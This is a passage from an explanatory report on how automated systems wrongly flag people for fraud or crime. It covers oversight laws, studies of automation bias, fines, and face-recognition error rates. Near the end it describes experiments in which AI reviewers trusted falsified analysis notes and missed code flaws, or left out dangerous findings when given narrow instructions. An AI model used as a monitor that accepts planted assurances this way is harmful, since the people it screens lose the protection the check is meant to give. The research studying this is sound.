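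Laux and Ruschemeier argue that providers cannot meet the duty just by displaying a notice, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. A line on the login page saying that people tend to over-rely on computers might make a caseworker aware of automation bias without changing anything she does. They also worry that a provider afraid of fines will overcorrect and design a system that casts doubt on all its own outputs. Reviewers would then reject correct outputs, which would harm users and the people they judge.

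They would like the technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI. They chose standards over a change to the Act partly because they thought the EU was unlikely to amend it soon, but the EU did so within a year. Article 14 still requires awareness of automation bias but does not require that the bias be reduced.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the same difficulty for inspectors. They can check whether a system has an override button, but ordinary compliance tests can't easily establish whether the person using the system would press it at the right moment. The problem extends beyond Europe. The paper lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the countries that already enforce similar but less specific requirements.

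### Britain, Australia and California

Britain inherited Article 22 from the EU and has since loosened it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions came into force in February 2026, organisations may generally make significant decisions by computer alone. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Organisations must give the people affected information about the decision and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act defines a decision as automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what qualifies.

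Human review in Britain has therefore largely moved from before the decision to after it, and happens when the person asks for it. This works for someone whose loan application a computer wrongly rejects, if a reviewer corrects the error the same day, but it works less well for a family when the computer has stopped a payment they live on. In the HMRC child benefit case described earlier, thousands of parents showed that they lived in Britain, but only after the payments had stopped.

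Australia has done less than it promised after Robodebt. In July 2023 the royal commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions in government services, under which people would have a clear way to challenge decisions and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit these decisions. The government accepted the idea of a framework and consulted on one from November 2024 to January 2025. A more modest duty will apply from 10 December 2026, when organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their computer programs make or substantially help to make. A Robodebt victim could have learned from such a policy that a program was involved, but it would not have entitled them to have a person review the debt.

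Australian law has a further difficulty. In a 2018 case, a taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive most of the interest on his tax debt. A majority of the Federal Court's appeal bench held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of making one. He lost because a computer had in effect decided his case, which was the reason the German borrower in SCHUFA could use the law.

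California has the most detailed definition of a human reviewer. Regulations under its consumer privacy law give people a right to notice of certain automated decisions, an explanation and, with exceptions, a way to opt out. A business avoids these duties if a person is properly involved, which requires someone who:

- knows how to interpret and use the system's output;
- reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information;
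- has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The rules cover decisions about loans, housing, education, jobs and healthcare, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They do not bind government agencies, so they would not have helped the people Michigan's system accused, even if those people had lived in California. As in the EU, a business can avoid the rules by naming a human reviewer. The definition makes it harder to count someone who only clicks "confirm" as a reviewer, but somebody would still have to check how the reviewer works.

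| Law | What it requires | Covers fixed rules? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No solely automated significant decisions, with three exceptions | Yes | In force; EU considering changes |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Systems that people can understand, override and stop; awareness of automation bias | Mostly no | Applies from December 2027, or August 2028 for regulated products |
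| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Information, human intervention and a way to contest | Yes | In force since February 2026 |
| Australia's Privacy Act | Disclosure in privacy policies | Yes | Applies from 10 December 2026 |
| California's privacy regulations | Notice, explanation and opt-out unless a qualified person decides | Yes | Businesses must comply by 1 January 2027 |

### Asking too much of the reviewer

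Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks rules like these can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some forbid solely automated decisions, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require the human's input to be meaningful. He argues that they all depend on people reliably telling when an algorithm is wrong, which people mostly can't do. If he is right, the rules let an agency defend a faulty system by pointing to the official who checks it, and blame that official when something goes wrong.

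Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that its plan for human oversight works. The public or its representatives could then approve or reject the proposal. The invented benefits office could run the planted-file test before its program started. If caseworkers confirmed half the false flags, the office could not list their review as a safeguard.

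The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, reached a similar conclusion in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). It lists twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight, including that reviewers know what to do, that they have the means and authority to override the system, and that the system will hand unusual cases over to a person. Benefits software will process a mid-month job change like any other case unless someone has built in a way to recognise it as unusual.

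The Supervisor also rejects the assumption that human oversight can make up for a poor system. A developer who expects a reviewer to catch errors has less reason to find them first. The report cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which observed that organisations install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. This problem is greatest when the system does outperform the operator. A caseworker with enough time and evidence can more easily improve on a fraud program whose flags are mostly false.

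Some of the Supervisor's examples are weaker than others. From 2017, police in Durham, England, used a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending, and officers often followed it when deciding whom to send to a rehabilitation programme. Frequent agreement alone doesn't show automation bias, since the officers may have reached the same view themselves. The Supervisor also says Robodebt staff processed debts without proper review because of targets. Staff did face that pressure, but most of the debts never reached a caseworker, so Robodebt is better evidence against removing reviewers than against relying on them.

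Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they could get. The system formally included human oversight because advisers could change the category, but they overrode fewer than one in a hundred of the results. According to the EDPS, advisers had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

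Drawing on earlier research, the Supervisor gives four conditions for effective oversight. Reviewers need a means to intervene, access to the relevant information, the freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. The Supervisor adds that they need enough time. Article 14 covers the means and the information fairly directly, but it does less to help a caseworker who has both and expects trouble if she clears too many people.

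### Why keep a person at all?

People do sometimes catch errors, and Green's evidence does not show otherwise. In research mentioned earlier, child-welfare workers corrected an algorithm's wrong advice, and in Michigan, fraud findings that involved staff were wrong about half as often as fully automated ones. Robodebt and MiDAS, the two systems that removed people from most cases, both produced huge numbers of false accusations. Even a weak reviewer could have stopped some of these, if only by making it impossible to send 20,000 letters a week.

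A person can also consider facts that the system has no field for. A caseworker who phones a claimant can quickly learn that she changed jobs in March, which the program might never detect from its payroll data. This advantage exists only if the reviewer can ask questions. A reviewer who sees only the data the computer has must judge it better than the computer does, and the experimental evidence is least encouraging on that point.

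Human review works best in appeals, because the person with the false label usually brings new evidence. The reviewer can then weigh the flag against a payslip, for example, instead of searching for reasons to doubt the flag. But few people appeal. In the earlier example, a national agency wrongly flagged 49,500 claimants. If 5% of them appealed, roughly the rate among TikTok users in the EU, and four in five won, the agency would clear 1,980 people and leave 47,520 with the label. A right to contest helps those who know about it, understand the accusation and have kept their documents.

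The remaining argument for human review is that it makes someone responsible. If a named official has to sign a fraud finding, a court can question that official about the reasons, which it can't do with a formula. The New York judge sought reasons from Adelphi University, which had none to give. But requiring a signature could shift the blame to the most junior person involved. In Australia, a rule that made each caseworker answerable for each debt would have missed the people who designed and approved the scheme. Green's proposal handles this better because it makes the agency answer for the system before anyone has to answer for an individual case.

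### Fines, rulings and withdrawn systems

The AI Act's oversight duties don't apply yet, so they can't have reduced false labels. The GDPR has applied for several years, and courts have used it to check whether claimed human review was real. In April 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam ruled on the case of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the flags. The court found that Uber had not shown the staff's role to be much more than symbolic, so it treated the closures as automated decisions. A judge later held Uber liable for €584,000 in penalties because it failed to provide the information the court had ordered.

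Regulators have also imposed fines. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, the Italian arm of the delivery company Glovo, €2.6 million, partly because it had not given riders a proper way to have a human review automated decisions about their work. The fine evidently did not fix the problem, since in November 2024 the authority fined Foodinho another €5 million, partly for automated decisions that included blocking riders' accounts. In 2025 Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 because it had not properly explained to customers with good credit why its automated system had refused them credit cards.

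These fines are large enough to hurt a company that ignores the rules. They don't show how many people still receive false labels, because none of the cases included a count from before and after the fine. Most of the fines were for a missing procedure or explanation, which a regulator can establish from documents. An office that has a procedure, employs reviewers and gives reasons would be harder to fine, even if its reviewers confirm almost everything the system produces.

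Human review has rarely been the reason governments have withdrawn whole systems. A Dutch court stopped SyRI, a government program that searched linked databases for possible welfare fraud, in February 2020 because the law behind it violated the right to private life. Poland abolished its job-centre algorithm in 2019, after the constitutional court ruled that the government needed a statute setting out what data the algorithm used. Advisers had been free to correct the algorithm for five years, but they played little part in its abolition.

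## Do more accurate systems end the harm?

A system that never applied a false label would need no human reviewer and no law governing the review. Face recognition is the best test of this idea because the US standards institute NIST has measured its errors for over two decades, and they have fallen substantially.

### How far the errors have fallen

In 2014, leading software failed to find the right person in about 4% of NIST's searches of a large mugshot database. By 2018, it failed in 0.2%. An algorithm from Idemia missed only 0.12% in a database of 12 million, according to *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* (Biometric Update, February 2023). The following year, NEC's algorithm missed 0.15% in a harder test, where the threshold let through a wrong candidate in only one in 1,000 searches for people who were not in the database (ID Tech Wire's *NIST's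 Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art*, 2024). The tests differed, so these figures are not exactly comparable.

The newest results are from August 2026. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its latest algorithm came first in most of NIST's search tests, and that on visa and border photographs it made over 40% fewer errors than the company's 2025 entry. Algorithms have also become better at matching difficult pictures. Grother placed a 2004 portrait of himself among photographs of 12 million other people, then searched with a full-profile photograph taken ten years later. Ten algorithms ranked the portrait first.

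There are strong reasons to rely on this progress. An upgrade improves every search as soon as a police force installs it, whereas training improves one reviewer at a time and may wear off. A better algorithm would also score some innocent people so low that officers would never see their names.

Public testing can speed up improvements in accuracy. Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 Gender Shades audit tested gender-inference software and named the companies behind it: Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test with the same photographs in a follow-up published in 2019. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5% at Microsoft, from 34.5% to 4.1% at Face++ and from 34.7% to 17.0% at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had rates of 31.4% and 22.5%.

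The difference suggests that publicity pushed the named companies to act, though they also knew which photographs the auditors would use. Both audits tested whether software could infer gender, which is a separate task from recognising a person. Microsoft later decided to retire the feature despite having the lowest of these error rates.

### Who still gets the false matches

In 2019 NIST found that many algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for some groups than for others. The gap has since narrowed in some products. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives examples from tests where each algorithm produced a false alarm in 0.2% of searches for eastern European women who were not in the database. One algorithm's false alarm rate was no more than three times as high for any other group, but another's was about 200 times as high for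 East Asian women, or roughly 40% of searches.

Part of that difference arises because the database held more East Asian women (94,115) than eastern European women (27,994), so there were more chances of a false match among East Asian women. After adjusting for this, the difference is still more than fiftyfold.

Better cameras will not close this gap. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that poor lighting or a badly angled camera makes software miss true matches, but false matches between similar faces occur even in pristine photographs, sometimes because the developer trained the algorithm on too few people from a group. A police force can instead set its match threshold to suit the group with the most false matches, as NIST advises. This produces fewer leads, as British forces complained.

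The best results are also a poor guide to the accuracy of the product a given office has bought. NIST's list for one-to-one comparison contains more than 350 algorithms. One that the company Iris ID entered in 2026 ranked 112th in its best category, where it missed 1.08% of true matches (Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*). Grother lists the continued use of old algorithms as a risk and recommends contracts that allow regular replacement.

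### A lower rate and a higher count

A more accurate system can still raise more false alerts if it scans more faces, because the number of false alerts is the error rate multiplied by the number of scans. If a city's cameras scan 100,000 faces and wrongly match one in 1,000, they raise 100 false alerts. If a new algorithm wrongly matches one in 10,000 but the city now scans 10 million faces, the number rises to 1,000, because the error rate fell tenfold while scanning grew a hundredfold.

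Each scan is now less likely to produce a false alert, but a person's risk also depends on how often the cameras scan them. If the same 100,000 residents used to pass a camera once and now pass one 100 times each, their average risk of a false alert rises from 0.1% to about 1%. In practice the alerts would fall on fewer people, because someone who looks like a wanted person is likely to be flagged repeatedly.

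Longer watchlists have the same effect as more scans. NIST gives the example of a casino that compares 10,000 visitors a day with photographs of 500 known cheats. An algorithm that wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million will produce about five false matches a day. If the casino buys an algorithm ten times as accurate and joins a scheme that lists 5,000 people, it will still get about five false matches a day.

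Scanning tends to grow. The Guardian reported that British police scanned nearly 4.7 million faces with live cameras in 2024, more than twice as many as the year before. But growth is not inevitable, and Detroit's police now run far fewer searches than they did in 2023. More scans also find more wanted people, so a higher count of false alerts does not prove that the cameras do more harm than good.

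### Why rarer errors are harder to catch

As a system improves, its reviewers see fewer false flags and may become worse at spotting them. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. People who rarely find a target tend to stop looking sooner and to want stronger evidence before reporting one.

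The effect also occurs in professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped mammograms that showed cancer into radiologists' ordinary work, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of them. They missed 12% when they read the same set in a laboratory where half the cases showed cancer.

Checking a face match is a different task, since the reviewer compares two pictures instead of searching one. Volunteers in Papesh and Goldinger (2014) compared pairs of photographs and missed more mismatches when only 10% of the pairs showed different people than when 50% did. Letting them look again or correct their first answer did not remove the effect. An earlier experiment by Markus Bindemann's team found no such effect, so the size of the effect in police work is uncertain.

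Even a large effect would not cancel the benefit of a better system, unless the office used that system to flag far more people. If an office receives 1,000 flags, 500 of them false, and its reviewers overlook 7% of the false ones, 35 people keep a false label. If a better system reduces the false flags to 10 and the reviewers overlook 30% of them, three people do. With 100 times as many flags from the better system, 300 people would keep a false label.

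The remaining errors also tend to involve harder cases. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* points out that the software is often more accurate than people and fails on difficult cases, where people may be unable to correct its errors. In 2015 David White and colleagues gave volunteers the lists of candidates that an Australian passport system produced, and the volunteers made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, although specialist examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate than both groups.

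Grother thinks people may still do better than software at recognising someone they know well, telling twins apart, and ruling someone out by a small feature that appears in only one of the pictures. Robert Dillon's scar might have ruled him out in this way.

Some of the harm would remain even if the error rate were zero. The software may have correctly matched Angela Lipps to the photograph on a fraudster's fake card, and Robodebt's computers did the arithmetic correctly.

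### Deleting the label

A company can also stop its system from using a label at all. In 2015 Google Photos, which sorts pictures by what they show, labelled photographs of Black software developer Jacky Alciné and a friend as "gorillas". Google apologised and blocked the label.

WIRED tested the app in 2018 with thousands of animal pictures. The app found baboons and orangutans but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp" or "monkey". When The New York Times repeated the test in May 2023, the app still could not find a gorilla, and neither could Apple's photo app. Google told the newspaper that the benefit of the label did not outweigh the risk of harm. Google has since added a search tool based on its Gemini models, so its app may give different results today.

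Blocking the label "gorilla" stopped Google Photos from repeating a deeply insulting error, and caused little inconvenience except to users with pictures of gorillas. But it also meant that nobody outside Google could tell whether the software still confused Black people with gorillas.

Deleting a label works best when a picture can't show whether the label is true, as with the "philanthropist" category in ImageNet. It helps less when an organisation needs the label to do its job. A benefits agency can't stop looking for fraud, and a school would have no reason to keep a gun detector that had the category "gun" blocked.

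### Right once and right every time

General-purpose models now answer many questions that they could not answer a year ago, and they can read documents and pictures as well as text. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows that their accuracy on one attempt can be misleading. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

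The best five models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. A model counted as reliable on a family of questions only if it answered all four variants correctly four times each. The five were reliable on 86% of families on average, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 92%. If every try had an independent 3% chance of error, a model would be reliable on only about 61% of families. The real figure is higher because the errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall in reliability came from questions that a model got wrong on every attempt, so asking it again would not have exposed the mistake.

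Errors in visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, made up 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning time raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reliability on mathematical and symbolic questions from 55% to 98%, but only from 67% to 70% on visual questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions, also found consistent weaknesses on tasks that people find easy.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the models would probably do better on a random sample of easy questions. People got 91% of the original questions right on a single try, fewer than the best models did, and nobody tested whether they would give the same answers sixteen times. Still, a model that reads one scanned payslip correctly for a benefits office may misread the next one.

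### Could a second AI do the checking?

Language models can defer to a tool's output much as people do, even though an AI reviewer could read all sixty of a caseworker's files in full without fatigue or pressure to meet a daily target. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had eleven model configurations look for security flaws in pairs of computer functions, one flawed and one repaired. They also gave the models notes from a program that analyses code, some of which they had falsified.

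When models received a false note that a missing safety check was present, the share of real flaws they found fell by up to 19 percentage points. False notes that a check was missing from the repaired code never significantly lowered accuracy. The models often looked for the check, found it and disputed the note.

This is mildly encouraging for people with false labels, because a fraud flag is a kind of alarm. But a fraud file also contains assurances. If a note in the invented claimant's file wrongly said the payroll records were up to date, an AI reviewer might accept it and lose the best reason to doubt the flag. Also, the models in the experiment could find the disputed check in the code they were given, whereas an innocent person's payslip may be missing from the file.

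Warnings in the instructions did not consistently reduce the models' reliance on the notes, and the most promising warning failed on new data. Verifying each note in a separate step and then showing the model which notes were wrong worked better. This recovered 12 points of accuracy for one model, but the gain for a second was smaller and not statistically significant.

The reviewer's instructions can also be too narrow. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four models, including the now old GPT-4o, 64 invented radiology cases that each described a lump in the lung and a second, dangerous finding. The models nearly always mentioned the second finding when asked to report everything significant, but did so in only 8% to 53% of cases when asked for a detailed work-up of the lump. In a further test of 24 scenarios, a separate model with open-ended instructions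 restored every omitted finding. Similarly, if a benefits office asks an AI only whether the records show two wages for April, the AI may answer "yes" without mentioning the final payslip.

How much a second checker helps depends on its error rate on the cases the first system got wrong, which can be far higher than its overall error rate. The national agency in the earlier example screened a million claimants and wrongly flagged 49,500. An AI reviewer that judges 98% of all claimants correctly makes 20,000 mistakes. If those mistakes are spread evenly across all claimants, 990 of the wrongly flagged people keep the label, but if they all fall on wrongly flagged people, 20,000 keep it.

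Buying the second model from another company may not be enough to prevent such overlap. Kelly and colleagues found that 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant of a spatial question but rarely failed the other three variants. Colour-coded warnings built from several models' ratings have the same weakness.

A second system is an independent check only if it does not receive the first one's result and was not trained on the same investigators' decisions. It also helps if the second system uses different evidence. Two face recognition algorithms that compare the same pair of photographs may both wrongly identify the culprit's twin, but a record showing that the twin was at work 300 miles away would expose the mistake. An agency can measure how often the second system repeats the first one's errors by running the planted-file test with files that the first system wrongly flagged.
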